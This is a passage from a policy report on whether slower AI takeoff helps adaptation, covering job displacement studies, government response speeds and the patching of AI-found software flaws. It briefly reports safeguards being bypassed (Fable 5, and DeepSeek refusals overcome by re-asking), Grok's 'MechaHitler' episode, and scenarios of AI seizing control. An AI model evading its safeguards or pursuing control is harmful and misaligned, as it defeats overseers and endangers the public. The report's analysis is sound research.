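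Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard (2025) found contrary evidence in Denmark, where they used government registers to track earnings and recorded hours after the adoption of AI chatbots. Two years later they found no effect, and their estimates were precise enough to rule out one larger than 2 percent. This is stronger evidence than an executive's impression, because the registers record what people earned. But the study covered people who had jobs and the chatbots of 2023 and 2024, so it is weak evidence about graduates looking for a first job or about AI that can complete a day's programming unaided.

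Esposito and Zhang looked for effects on employment across 72 American industries, separating workplaces that existed before ChatGPT from those that opened later. From late 2022 to early 2026, the older workplaces lost jobs equal to 13.6 percent of the industries' 2019 employment, no faster than before, and new workplaces added more jobs than that. The loss was 1.1 percentage points larger in industries one standard deviation more exposed to language models, but with a standard error of 1.9 points, the difference is indistinguishable from zero.

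This doesn't contradict the payroll studies, because industry totals are too coarse to show a loss confined to young workers. Suppose people aged 22 to 25 hold 8 percent of an industry's jobs. If employers cut 16 percent of those jobs and changed nothing else, the industry would lose 1.3 percent of its jobs, a drop that Esposito and Zhang's comparison could easily miss.

Among telephone operators, incumbents fared worse than newcomers. If the payroll studies are right that AI caused the job losses they found, its effect has so far been the opposite, with losses appearing among newcomers while people who already had jobs kept them. Nobody yet knows whether those newcomers found comparable work elsewhere.

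### Why losses may appear before new jobs

Esposito and Zhang, who work for the AI company micro1, think job losses from a new technology tend to come before job gains. A software company that already has customers and a queue of support requests can use AI to answer them with fewer hours of work as soon as it has set the system up. A founder who uses AI to write a new program still has to find out whether anyone wants it, make it reliable, get approvals and attract customers, and may work alone for a year or more before hiring. Existing firms also take time to sell more, even once they can produce more cheaply.

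They put this into an economic model in which AI computing becomes 50 percent more efficient and starting a new project becomes easier. If the efficiency gain comes all at once, paid hours fall by 4.6 percent immediately and recover after about three years. If the same gain spreads over seven years, hours fall by at most 0.23 percent and recover just before the seventh year. The largest loss in the model is one-twentieth as large when the change is gradual, because new work has time to grow as the old work shrinks.

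The recovery depends on how fast existing firms expand. Esposito and Zhang assume that this expansion has a half-life of about three and a half years. If existing firms never expanded, and only new products replaced the lost work, recovery from the sudden gain would take about 11 years. They tested whether they could infer the true speed from American payrolls and found that they couldn't. The data rule out a sudden gain of that size, since nobody has seen a fall of 4.6 percent, but given how fast AI has actually spread, they are consistent with almost any speed of expansion, and also with AI having had no effect on payrolls.

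Two studies that Esposito and Zhang cite compared industries by how well AI can do the tasks involved in founding a firm. After ChatGPT appeared, the number of new firms in industries where AI does these tasks better rose by more than 10 percent in one study and about 20 percent in the other. Many of these firms are small and some employ nobody. Payrolls at newly opened workplaces do not yet show extra growth in exposed industries. There is therefore evidence of both losses among young workers and a surge in new firms, but the jobs those firms might create are still a prediction.

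### Whether AI also helps people adjust

If AI speeds up the loss of jobs, it might also speed up the recovery. It could tutor a laid-off clerk in a new occupation, find vacancies the clerk would have missed, or make it easier to start a business. The evidence cited here measures only the last of these effects, by counting new firms. The counts don't show whether displaced workers started those firms or were hired by them.

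The way people learn to use AI gives some support to the idea of faster retraining. The St. Louis Fed found that experience in one area carries over to others, which suggests that a worker who knows the tools will adapt more easily to a job that requires them. But learning to use a chatbot for more of one's current tasks is a much smaller change than moving from office work to nursing. AI may also soon be able to perform the skills it can teach quickly, in which case the clerk would have to change jobs again.

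In Levy Yeyati's model of the retraining queue, faster learning helps less as the queue grows. If AI tutoring doubled the speed of learning, a displaced worker who faced no queue would reach a new job in under five months instead of nine and a half. With a queue equal to one year's capacity, the wait would fall from 17 months to 13. With a queue equal to four years' capacity, it would stay at about four years, because the number of places would be the limit and faster learners would only reach the back of the queue sooner. To shorten that wait, AI would also have to create places, by letting each instructor teach more people or by helping employers open more jobs, and no study here measures whether it does.

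## How fast governments and other public institutions respond

Public institutions respond at different speeds. In 2020 the US government began paying households within a month of declaring a pandemic emergency, but it took seven years to widen its aid for workers displaced by Chinese imports. Governments at the United Nations talked about autonomous weapons for 13 years before they agreed to start drafting rules. The table measures each delay from an event that was public at the time.

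| Response | Start | End | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| US export controls on an AI model | Anthropic releases the model, 9 June 2026 | Government issues the order, 12 June 2026 | 3 days |
| US pandemic payments | President declares an emergency, 13 March 2020 | First payments arrive, 11 April 2020 | 29 days |
| Wider US aid for workers displaced by trade | China joins the World Trade Organization, December 2001 | Congress changes the rules, February 2009 | 7 years |
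| International rules on autonomous weapons | Governments agree to hold talks, November 2013 | Governments agree to start drafting, November 2026 | 13 years, and no rules yet |

The longest of the four delays is about 1,600 times the shortest, so an average would not represent any of them. Anyone who argues that governments are too slow for AI therefore has to specify which kind of response they mean.

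### Late aid for workers displaced by trade

Long before the China shock, the United States had a programme for people who lost their jobs to imports. Congress created Trade Adjustment Assistance in 1962 and made it easier to use in 1974. It paid for retraining and extra months of unemployment benefits. Before workers could apply, a group of them, their union or their employer had to petition the Labor Department, which then investigated whether trade had caused the layoffs.

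When Chinese imports began to surge in 2001, the programme excluded most service workers and some people whose employers moved production to countries without a US trade agreement, such as China. Congress closed both gaps in February 2009, about a year before the shock stopped growing. The changes were part of the emergency stimulus law it passed during the financial crisis.

Up to 2007, government payments of all kinds rose in exposed areas by roughly a hundred times as much as trade adjustment payments did. Autor and colleagues found that the increase through 2019 came mainly from Social Security and Medicare, the public pension and health insurance systems. These systems responded without any new decision by Congress, but they weren't designed to get people back to work and could be slow to help. A worker laid off at 50 who did not qualify for disability benefits had to wait 12 years for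 the earliest retirement pension and 15 for Medicare.

Politics also affected who applied for trade adjustment aid. Workers were less likely to petition in districts whose members of Congress criticized the programme. The programme's legal authority ran out in July 2022, and the Labor Department stopped certifying new groups of workers.

### Thirteen years of talks about autonomous weapons

In November 2013, the members of a UN convention on conventional weapons agreed to discuss weapons that select and attack targets without a human decision. On 21 November 2026, as The Science Diplomat reported that month, they agreed to start developing rules. Experts have two years to draw up a text, so any rules will come at least 15 years after the members agreed to hold talks. The governments have not decided whether the rules will be legally binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path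 to a nonbinding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules.

The convention works by consensus, which lets any one member block a decision. Campaigners against landmines faced the same obstacle in the 1990s, so Canada and other governments negotiated outside the convention. They began in October 1996 and signed a treaty banning the mines in December 1997, but the United States, Russia and China did not join. International agreement can therefore be fairly quick among countries that already agree, but it takes far longer when it must include the countries with the most to give up. Rules for advanced AI would be of little use without the United States and China.

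### Pandemic payments within a month

In the week after the president declared a national emergency in March 2020, more than three million Americans claimed unemployment benefits, over ten times the usual number. The Senate approved a relief law by 96 votes to 0, and the president signed it on 27 March. Payments of up to $1,200 per adult began reaching bank accounts 15 days later. By early June the government had sent about 159 million payments.

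The payments arrived fastest for the millions of people whose bank details the tax authority already had from recent returns. People who hadn't given their details waited for a cheque, and many who hadn't filed had to register. Self-employed people, who newly qualified for unemployment benefits, often waited even longer for them because each state had to set up a new programme.

Speed also made the aid less precise. Congress gave every unemployed person the same extra $600 a week, partly because many state computer systems were too old to work out individual amounts. As a result, many people received more than they had earned at work.

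### A visible crisis, existing machinery and an agreed remedy

Three conditions helped in March 2020. Everyone could see the crisis, the government had a way to pay people, and both parties agreed on the remedy. Later that year, the first two conditions were not enough without the third. The extra $600 ran out at the end of July, when the pandemic was still killing hundreds of Americans a day. The parties took five months to agree on a replacement, and in the meantime there was only a smaller stopgap that the president ordered in August. Direct payments began two days after the president signed the new law on 27 December.

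Systems already in place made delivery faster. The first tax rebates went out 75 days after Congress approved them in February 2008. The wait was 15 days for the payments that began in April 2020 and two days for those that began that December, when the tax authority had already made almost the same payments a few months earlier.

Trade aid met only some of these conditions. A programme existed but was narrow, and the losses came town by town, so the whole country never saw them at once. AI could cause sudden or gradual job losses. Governments might send cheques within weeks of a sudden wave of layoffs, but they might not respond to a gradual decline in hiring for years, even if as many people eventually lost their jobs.

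### A three-day order that may have missed

Governments can also act quickly on AI itself. On 9 June 2026 the AI company Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model with strong hacking abilities and safeguards meant to block their misuse. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company received a US government order at 5:21 p.m. on 12 June barring all foreign nationals from using the model. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality, so it switched the model off for everyone.

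The order used existing powers over exports and needed no vote in Congress. Officials had learned that researchers at Amazon could get around Fable 5's safeguards and have it identify flaws in software. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several less capable models found the same flaws. It also reports that one flaw came with a demonstration of how to exploit it, which every model Anthropic tested could reproduce. If this is right, other models still had the ability that worried officials after the order removed Fable 5.

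Anthropic had an obvious interest in that conclusion, though the government did lift the controls after 18 days. By then Anthropic had trained a filter that blocked the technique more than 99 percent of the time but also blocked harmless requests more often. Tech Brew's *Anthropic’s top models are back* quotes Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, who called the suspension an "own goal" for the United States because it could push companies towards less restricted Chinese models.

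The government had reason to act before it knew everything, since a dangerous model can do harm while officials study it. But unlike cash, which helps a household whatever caused its loss, a restriction on a model helps only if officials have correctly identified what the model adds. That requires testing, which delays the response unless it began before the release. Anthropic has since promised the government earlier access to models that advance abilities relevant to national security.

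### Where a response can act

An order to withdraw a model is only one way to respond. Bernardi and colleagues divide the path from an AI system to the damage it causes into five steps: someone develops a capability, it spreads, someone uses it in a risky way, the use causes an initial harm, and that harm has wider effects. Governments and companies can intervene before each step. Bernardi and colleagues call interventions before the last three steps avoidance, defence and remedy, and these three make up adaptation in their narrower sense.

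Suppose criminals could use AI to attack a power grid. Before anyone attacks, governments can make an attack harder or riskier, for instance by agreeing to track and prosecute attackers (avoidance). The grid's operator can find and fix flaws in its software so that the attack fails (defence). Hospitals can install backup generators, and cities can practise restarting the grid, so that a successful attack kills fewer people (remedy). Trade adjustment aid was a remedy in this sense, which helps explain why it came late, since people rarely demand a remedy until they have been harmed.

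Bernardi and colleagues argue that adaptation will matter more over time because dangerous capabilities get cheaper to reproduce. In 2020, the computing needed to train OpenAI's GPT-3 cost an estimated $4.6 million or more. Two years later, another company offered the same performance for about a tenth of that. A government can watch a handful of large developers, but watching thousands of small ones would be impractical and intrusive.

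To adapt, a society has to repeatedly identify a risk, choose a response, carry it out and measure whether it worked. This cycle can stall even when the first steps go well. For example, governments took decades to act against smoking after its dangers were widely understood. Bernardi and colleagues give three reasons why people may fail to carry out a known response: too few of the people involved understand it, no institution has the money and skills to do it, or several countries have to act together. They add that some harms may be irreversible by the time the cycle is complete.

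### The adaptation buffer

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, observes that a new AI capability first appears in a few expensive models and later becomes cheap enough for almost anyone to get. Toner calls the time in between an adaptation buffer. During it, defenders know what criminals will soon be able to do, and they have until it ends to prepare.

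Toner argues against the idea that governments should keep dangerous AI out of the wrong hands indefinitely. That might be feasible if only the most advanced models were dangerous, because they require enormous computing clusters. But helping a novice attack a power grid takes a fixed level of capability, and the hardware needed to reach it may shrink from a world-class cluster to a good gaming computer in only a couple of years. Restrictions would have to cover more and more people and would become less and less effective.

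Companies can make a buffer end later by keeping their best models private for longer, and researchers can make it start earlier by forecasting a capability before it arrives. If researchers foresee a capability six months before it appears, and it becomes widely available six months after it appears, defenders have a year to prepare instead of six months.

Toner does not promise that this will be enough. If AI advanced so fast that several new threats arrived within a few years, along with economic and political upheaval, Toner would not "particularly like our chances." The proposal is about people misusing AI, and Toner is much less confident that adaptation would work against an AI that was trying to take control.

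### When the Mythos buffer ended

Project Glasswing, which Anthropic launched on 7 April 2026, created a measurable buffer. Anthropic had built a model, Claude Mythos Preview, that could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. Instead of releasing it publicly, the company initially gave it to about 50 selected organizations, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, so that they could secure their software first (Anthropic, 2026).

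The length of the buffer depends on what counts as wide availability.

| Possible end of the buffer | Date | Time since 7 April |
|---|---|---|
| UK testers report that an OpenAI model is nearly as capable | 30 April | 3 weeks |
| Anthropic releases Fable 5, a model of the same class with safeguards | 9 June | 9 weeks |
| Chinese lab Z.ai plans to publish GLM-5.3, which anyone could run without safeguards | about 28 August | 20 weeks |

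Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reports that the OpenAI model, GPT-5.5, completed a 32-step simulated attack on a company in two of ten attempts, compared with three of ten for Mythos. No earlier model had completed it. Schneier's *OpenAI's GPT-5.5 is as Good as Mythos at Finding Security Vulnerabilities* (2026) notes that GPT-5.5 was generally available by mid-May. OpenAI could still monitor its users and block some requests, as Anthropic could with Fable 5, so neither release gave criminals the full capability.

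The third date fits Toner's definition best, because nobody can withdraw or monitor a model once its weights, the numbers that make it work, are public. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), Z.ai said on 14 August that it would delay publishing the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws. In Z.ai's tests, GLM-5.3 beat Fable 5 at finding known flaws and nearly matched it at exploiting them.

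A developer's own scores may overstate its model's ability. In July the security press reported that Z.ai's previous model, GLM-5.2, matched Mythos at finding bugs. But when the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested GLM-5.2 on a wider range of hacking tasks, it performed about as well as American models from the previous November and February. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the gap between the best closed and open models at four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. If that gap held for Mythos, the buffer before open models caught up with it would have ended between early August and early November. AISI warns that open models may not repeat the recent jump in ability on the same schedule.

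### What defenders achieved, and what they left undone

Companies that owned their code used the time to find and fix many flaws. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), a progress report from 22 May, reports that the company and its partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws in important software. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found with an older model two versions earlier. Other businesses, using a weaker model already on sale, patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. Later in the year, Microsoft released nearly 1,000 patches on a single day. Runtime (2026) reports that by then Microsoft had issued more patches in 2026 than in the two previous years combined.

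Progress was much slower in open-source software, which anyone may use and volunteers often maintain. Anthropic scanned more than 1,000 such projects itself. The first column below combines Anthropic's progress report with figures that Coopersmith copied from the company's website in May (*Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, 2026). The second comes from *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026), an audit for the security company VulnCheck. The third comes from the current dashboard (Anthropic, 2026), which includes flaws that other Claude models found.

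| Open-source software | 22 May | Late August | 2 November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 26,153 | 37,966 |
| Reported to the people who maintain the software | 1,596 | not given | 5,087 |
| Known to be patched | 97 | 421 | 629 |

Two and a half weeks before the release of Fable 5, maintainers had patched 6 percent of the flaws Anthropic had reported. Around the time Z.ai planned to publish GLM-5.3, they had patched only 421 in total. From May to November, Anthropic reported about 21 flaws a day and maintainers patched about three, so the number of unpatched flaws roughly tripled, from 1,500 to 4,460.

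People caused the delay at every stage. Outside experts had to check that each flaw was real, someone had to write a report, and a maintainer had to design a fix that broke nothing else. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down. Serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average, but that average can include only flaws already patched, so it probably understates the time needed. Users also remain exposed until they install the patch.

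The backlog may look worse than it is. Maintainers sometimes fix flaws without announcing it, and well over half of the reports in the November total were sent without an independent check, so some may describe flaws that don't exist. Finding 4,460 flaws also didn't make the software any weaker, but the flaws are dangerous because criminals will soon be able to look for them too.

Critics doubt some of the figures. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, complained that Anthropic withheld the details needed to check its claims. Garrity found only 202 fixed flaws in Anthropic's detailed records, compared with a headline count of 421. Among flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5 percent as serious and the maintainers 51.3 percent. So defenders probably faced fewer serious flaws than the early announcements implied, but by any count they had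 fixed only a small share of them.

The buffer was also shorter for some organizations than for others. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced on 2 June that about 150 more organizations would join, many of them in fields the first group had hardly covered, such as power, water and health care. These new members had one week before the release of Fable 5 and about 12 weeks before the planned release of GLM-5.3. Anthropic expected many other companies to have models as capable as Mythos within 6 to 12 months. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 ten weeks after the June announcement.

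### Short buffers and early preparation

One objection to relying on buffers is that they are too short for the slowest defenders and that no single company controls when they end. Anthropic could keep its own model private, but it couldn't stop OpenAI or Z.ai from building a similar one. Safeguards can also fail. When the open-weight model DeepSeek V4-Pro refused some of AISI's hacking tasks, the testers got past the refusals by asking again. A long simulated attack cost only about $1.19 with DeepSeek's model, compared with $85 with the older closed models that AISI used for comparison.

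Longer restrictions would also hinder defenders. When the AI company Hugging Face investigated a breach involving OpenAI's models, safeguards blocked American models from helping, so Hugging Face used GLM-5.2.

Toner answers that preparation can begin before a capability appears. Many useful defences don't depend on knowing which flaw an attacker will use. A water company can require a second proof of identity at login, keep good records of network activity and practise running its pumps by hand, all of which would also help against human hackers. Bernardi and colleagues give the example of two US government research agencies that funded work on hardening infrastructure because they expected AI to get better at finding flaws.

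Preparing early is difficult because it has to happen without the visible crisis that made governments act so quickly in 2020. Forecasts rarely lead to unanimous votes like the 96 to 0 vote that year. Administrative systems are easier to build in advance, because people can support them without agreeing on which danger will come first. For example, the US tax authority had collected bank details for other purposes and could use them when the pandemic came.

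Slow institutions gain more from starting early than from a slightly longer buffer between when an AI ability first appears and when it spreads. Suppose a hospital needs 18 months to replace the old software that runs its scanners, and a new hacking ability spreads to criminals five months after it first appears. If the hospital starts when the ability appears, it will finish eight months too late even if AI companies double the buffer to ten months. To be ready without any extension, it has to start 13 months before anyone has built a model with that ability.

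## The takeoff arguments tested against the measured rates

Adaptation half-lives of ten years and one month lead to very different conclusions about the same takeoff. How much a slower takeoff would help depends on how much adapting people still have to do when the change is complete.

### What remains undone when the change is complete

Suppose a change arrives evenly over T years and then stops, and people close the gap at a constant rate λ, as in the simplest model. They have had s years to absorb whatever arrived s years before the end, so a share e^(−λs) of that part remains. The average over the whole period is

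share undone = (1 − e^(−λT))/(λT)

| Half-life | Roughly the pace of | Change takes 1 year | Change takes 4 years | Change takes 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | American places that lost factory jobs to Chinese imports | 97% | 87% | 54% |
| 2 years | People patching open-source software | 85% | 54% | 14% |
| 1 month | A company fixing its own product | 12% | 3% | under 1% |

The table is this report's own illustration, and the constant rates are an assumption. The two-year figure comes from Anthropic's counts of flaws in open-source software. Between May and November 2026, maintainers patched about 530 flaws while about 3,000 remained open on average, which implies a half-life of about 21 months. The true half-life is probably shorter, because some fixes were unannounced and some reports were mistaken. Nobody has measured the one-month figure, but Anthropic took less than three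 weeks to train a filter against a known way around Fable 5's safeguards.

If the change takes four years instead of one, the share of adjustment still undone falls by 30 percentage points for a half-life of two years, but by only 9 points for a half-life of either ten years or one month. The drop is largest, at 39 points, for a half-life of about ten months. The choice between a one-year and a four-year takeoff matters most to people and institutions that adapt in months to a few years, and little to displaced incumbents, who would still have most of their adjustment to make in both cases.

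For workers, T is the time their employers take to adopt AI, which may be much longer than the takeoff. Suppose AI became fully capable in one year but employers took ten years to adopt it. Workers whose adjustment has a ten-year half-life would have 72 percent of it left at the end of adoption, compared with 97 percent if adoption had also taken one year.

Assuming that change arrives evenly also makes a fast takeoff look easier than it might be. In Gan's 18-month takeoff, half of the capability gain comes in the last three months. If the need to adapt grew on the same schedule, a company with a one-month half-life would have 22 percent of its adaptation unfinished at the end, compared with 8 percent if the change had arrived evenly. With a two-year half-life, it would have 85 percent unfinished, compared with 78 percent.

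### Who has to adapt to each danger

Displaced factory workers recover slowly, but that is poor evidence of how quickly a security team can fix a bank's software, because each danger requires different people to adapt.

| Danger | Who has to adapt | Measured rates |
|---|---|---|
| Lasting job loss | Displaced workers and the employers who might hire them | Half-lives of 5 to 17 years, and in Brazil a gap that grew |
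| Misuse of AI | AI companies, software maintainers, operators of hospitals and power grids, regulators | About two years for open-source patches; days to weeks for some safeguards |
| Loss of control over AI | AI companies and the governments that oversee them | No half-life; government responses took from 3 days to more than 13 years |

Narayanan and Kapoor make a similar distinction in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026). They were answering the journalist Derek Thompson, who accepts their view of jobs but is more worried about safety. They argue that job losses will be gradual because adoption is slow. An attacker doesn't have to reorganize a company before doing harm, so their argument about misuse depends instead on whether attackers or defenders gain more from a new ability.

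For misuse, the adaptation buffer matters more than the length of the takeoff. Suppose criminals get a new hacking ability five months after it first appears, and defenders start patching the flaws it can find on the first day. If the number of unpatched flaws has a half-life of two years, 87 percent are still open when criminals get the ability. Doubling the buffer to ten months lowers this to 75 percent. With a half-life of one month, only 3 percent are open after five months.

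Sarma and colleagues recommend that governments base security measures on what AI has been shown to do, and labour measures on observed effects on jobs. A model that can help design a dangerous pathogen is a concern as soon as it exists, even if nobody sells it. But they warn that unemployment insurance, retraining capacity and portable benefits take years to build. If governments wait for mass layoffs before starting, workers will go through the worst of the transition without this support.

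### A slower takeoff helps developers more than workers

The argument that a slower takeoff is safer assumes that people can do most of what they need to do in the extra time. The evidence supports this assumption for AI companies that fix their own products, partly supports it for software maintainers, and contradicts it for displaced workers. Legislatures can act in weeks when they agree on a remedy, but a few extra years may not be enough when they don't.

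More time could be valuable inside AI companies even if nobody else can use it. Scott Alexander estimates in *My AI Opinions* that an excellent safety team with years to work and plenty of computing power would make the chance of catastrophe 20 percentage points lower than a mediocre team rushed by its company would. This is a personal judgement, and part of the difference would come from talent and computing power rather than time.

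If workers recover at a constant rate, the speed of change has no effect on their total loss. Suppose a worker who loses a job earns $10,000 a year less than before, and that gap halves every ten years. Ignoring retirement, the losses eventually add up to about $144,000, regardless of how many other people lose their jobs in the same year. Slower change would reduce that total only if people recovered faster when fewer of them needed help, or if it gave governments time to protect them.

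Davis and von Wachter's results suggest crowding slows recovery, though weak demand may explain part of those results. In Levy Yeyati's main scenario, AI displaces 31.5 percent of the workforce, and the retraining system can handle 2.6 percent a year. Retraining everyone would take at least 12 years, however quickly the jobs disappeared. If nobody gave up, the average wait would be at least five and a half years if the jobs disappeared over one year, and at least four years if they disappeared over four. If they disappeared evenly over 20 years, the queue would stay short and the wait would be about 15 months.

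Even with crowding, then, three extra years would not help displaced workers much, but more retraining places might. In Levy Yeyati's model, doubling retraining capacity cuts the cost that one more displaced worker imposes on the rest of the queue from 1.29 years of average earnings to 0.31. With half the capacity, 24 percent of displaced workers leave the labour force for good on the slower path and 45 percent on the faster one. But nobody has measured any country's retraining capacity.

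*The Labor Market Incidence of New Technologies* (Fan, 2025) also compares gradual and rapid change. In its model, workers choose occupations that suit their skills and face obstacles to switching. During the gradual automation of recent decades, changes in employment absorbed about two-thirds of the shifts in demand for labour, and workers made up about half of their wage losses by switching occupations. Fan then simulated AI reaching the same scale by 2030. In that simulation, changes in employment at first absorbed less than a third of the shifts, and workers made up only about a third of their losses.

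Some of that difference would appear at any constant rate, because workers in the fast scenario have had less time to move. AI also affects different occupations from earlier automation, so speed isn't the only difference. Fan's results are good evidence that rapid change would do more harm at first, but weaker evidence that it would do more harm in total.

A four-year takeoff would probably be safer than a one-year takeoff, mainly because developers and well-staffed defenders could fix more problems. Displaced workers wouldn't benefit much unless the change took decades or they had many more jobs and training places to move into.

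### Slow adoption spreads out job losses but does not prevent misuse

The evidence supports Narayanan and Kapoor's premise that organizations adopt new technology gradually. American factories needed about two decades from the start of rapid electrification to get half their power from electric motors, and AI assisted with only about 6 percent of American working hours in mid-2026. Daniel Kokotajlo's forecasting record also supports the premise. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* reports that his 2021 predictions about AI in 2026 were strikingly accurate on the technology but mostly wrong on its social effects, which Kokotajlo has conceded.

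Their conclusion is weaker for individual workplaces, which can still lose most of their jobs at once, as telephone exchanges did. Workers elsewhere may have more time to prepare, but only if they can tell that their employer will be next.

The premise that AI causes harm only as fast as cautious users adopt it is false for misuse, as Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge. Users also don't always become cautious after a failure. Grok, the social network X's chatbot, began calling itself "MechaHitler" after X released an untested update. AI Futures Project notes that X briefly took Grok down and then restored it, and that millions of people kept asking it factual questions. Driverless cars lost access to California freeways over errors that hurt nobody, but unlike chatbots, they needed official permission.

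Narayanan and Kapoor give a separate reason to expect defenders to cope. Automated tools have for years been far better than unaided people at finding certain software flaws. Anyone could download these tools, but they came to be used mainly for defence because defenders could run them on their own systems, with better access than attackers had. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that the transition was rough, and that for a while fifteen-year-olds could take down major shopping sites and search engines.

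The precedent shows that giving everyone a powerful tool need not favour attackers permanently. But in 2026 Anthropic reported open-source flaws much faster than maintainers patched them, and an attacker needs only one unpatched flaw. Biological attacks may be easier to defend against, because an attacker would also need materials, equipment and practical skill. Governments can screen orders for synthetic DNA and track dangerous materials without knowing which AI model an attacker might use.

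Narayanan and Kapoor prefer to protect against misuse through resilience, meaning better defences throughout society. They recognize that this requires legislation, funding and cooperation among many agencies, which they think the US government does badly. Restricting a model needs only an executive order, but they expect open models to match the restricted one within months. Governments can therefore act fastest on the measure that Narayanan and Kapoor think will work least well. Slow adoption may still spread job losses over many years, but protection against misuse depends on how quickly defenders prepare.

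### The economy may give too little warning

By Alexander's median estimates, superhuman AI arrives four years after AGI, but firms need ten years to use AGI for half of all knowledge-work jobs. On those numbers, the economic warning that Christiano expects would come too late, six years after superhuman AI.

Christiano's scenario doesn't require that much adoption, since a few technology companies could produce most of the visible growth. But by July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic together had reached $100 billion in annualized revenue, about a third of 1 percent of US output. Christiano imagined 10 to 20 percent for Google and its peers. The economic effects so far have given people who follow AI some warning, but most people have not yet seen the economy transformed.

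Gradual technical progress doesn't guarantee more time to adapt. AI Futures Project agrees that AI will improve without sudden jumps, but compares its progress to the face of Mount Everest, which is continuous but too steep to ski. Even if each system is only slightly better than the last, firms may have no time to build anything with one before the next arrives.

AI could also become much better at AI research without becoming equally useful elsewhere. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the narrow abilities that speed up AI research from the broad ones that the economy needs. If only the narrow abilities improved quickly, AI companies would progress rapidly while the effects on other businesses remained modest. Sarma and colleagues point out that outsiders would then see little of what was happening in the laboratories until companies decided to release their systems.

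Cautious adoption may also prevent the accidents that would alarm people. Alexander expects people to give AI control of dangerous systems slowly, starting with small parts and fixing the errors before going further. AI might therefore become superhuman in a laboratory before it controls anything important enough to cause a frightening failure, and by then it might be clever enough not to act rashly.

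In 2026, Anthropic's tests of Mythos gave a clearer warning about hacking than economic statistics did. Earlier that year, Sarma and colleagues observed that AI had passed professional exams and many other milestones, but no single one had dramatically changed policy. The US order against Fable 5 in June was an exception, but officials may have misjudged what the model added. Economic growth is therefore a poor substitute for testing AI directly, and tests help only if governments see the results and know how to respond.

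### Capability can outrun some institutions

Governments have acted quickly in emergencies when they could use existing powers or systems, as they did with the pandemic payments and the order against Fable 5. They have been much slower when they had to agree on a new remedy or negotiate with rivals. The claim that AI will outrun society assumes that public institutions are slow even in an emergency, which is not true in general.

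An agreement to pause AI would need that slower kind of action. Alexander gives a 40 percent chance that the United States and China agree on a well-designed pause before the point of no return, and only a 15 percent chance that talks would succeed if the United States sought one today. These are guesses, but the 13 years of talks about autonomous weapons give reason for pessimism.

Even institutions that adapt quickly could not keep up with a very fast takeoff. If a takeoff lasted one week, a company with a one-month half-life would still have about 85 percent of its adapting to do at the end, and only safeguards already in place would help. Few current forecasts predict a takeoff nearly that short, though Yudkowsky's threshold could produce one.

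The argument also assumes that whoever used AI to seize power would not have to wait for most people to adopt it. AI can influence events without being widely used. AI Futures Project notes that one chatbot session could produce a country's tariff policy. Some journalists suspected that this had happened in the United States in 2025, because four popular models suggested a similar formula, but the government denied it. Even if the journalists were right, officials chose to follow the advice and could have reversed the policy. Taking control against determined opposition would be much harder, and the adoption figures don't show how much AI would have to be running to make that possible.

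Narrow progress could make such a takeover less likely, because an AI that was very good at improving AI models might still be poor at persuading officials or running factories. Cunningham and colleagues also point out that an acceleration can end when research runs short of computing power, data or human judgement.

AI can therefore improve faster than displaced workers recover and faster than legislatures pass contested laws. Whether people would lose control before they could respond depends on how soon AI could take control and how quickly a few companies and governments could stop it, and we can't estimate either from labour-market data.

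### How AI differs from the historical cases

Most earlier shocks left displaced workers with other jobs to move into. AI may leave fewer, because it affects many jobs that use similar skills. An insurance examiner might once have moved into bookkeeping or contract review, but AI can do much of that work too. Fan estimates that this clustering of automation in jobs with similar skills, which also occurred in earlier automation, reduces workers' ability to move to other occupations by about a third. Even in the long-run version of Fan's model, workers recover only about a fifth of their wage losses by changing occupation.

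To measure which jobs AI affects, Fan used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, to classify whether AI could do each of 19,200 tasks, and it classified about a third as tasks AI could do. Newer models can do more, so Fan probably underestimates how many related occupations AI will affect. *The Structure of Occupational Mobility in France* (2024) cites research in which related skills help people change occupations, but this requires some related occupations that AI doesn't affect. AI's effect on related occupations therefore makes the historical half-lives too short. Fan also found that cognitive skills transfer between jobs more easily than manual ones, which would partly offset this effect.

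The trade shocks were also regional. Someone who lost a job in North Hickory could move to a growing city, though few did. If AI affected every region at once, there would be fewer places to move to, and recovery would take longer. But a national shock would be easier to see, which could speed up the government's response, as it did in 2020. AI could also make the country richer and create demand for other work, which would shorten the recovery.

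Chinese competition eventually stopped growing, but AI may keep improving while people adjust to it. A worker who retrains could lose the new job too. That would leave more adjustment undone than the table shows, because the table covers only changes that stop after T years.

Economists have probably paid more attention to shocks that did lasting damage than to milder ones such as the surge in Japanese imports. If many milder cases have gone unstudied, the typical recovery is faster than the measured half-lives suggest. This matters less for a full takeoff, which would be a large shock.

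Older technologies spread slowly partly because they required expensive equipment. AI reaches most offices as software, so it should spread faster than they did. It still needs some installation, and OpenAI has sent engineers to help customers such as the tractor maker John Deere fit AI into their work. Faster adoption would bring the benefits sooner, but workers would also lose their jobs over a shorter period and would not recover any faster.

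AI might itself change how fast societies adapt, beyond helping firms install it and tutoring displaced workers. If it can both find flaws and write reliable patches, the half-life for open-source software could fall from years to weeks, though attackers would work faster too. AI could draft a treaty in minutes, but governments would still have to agree to it.

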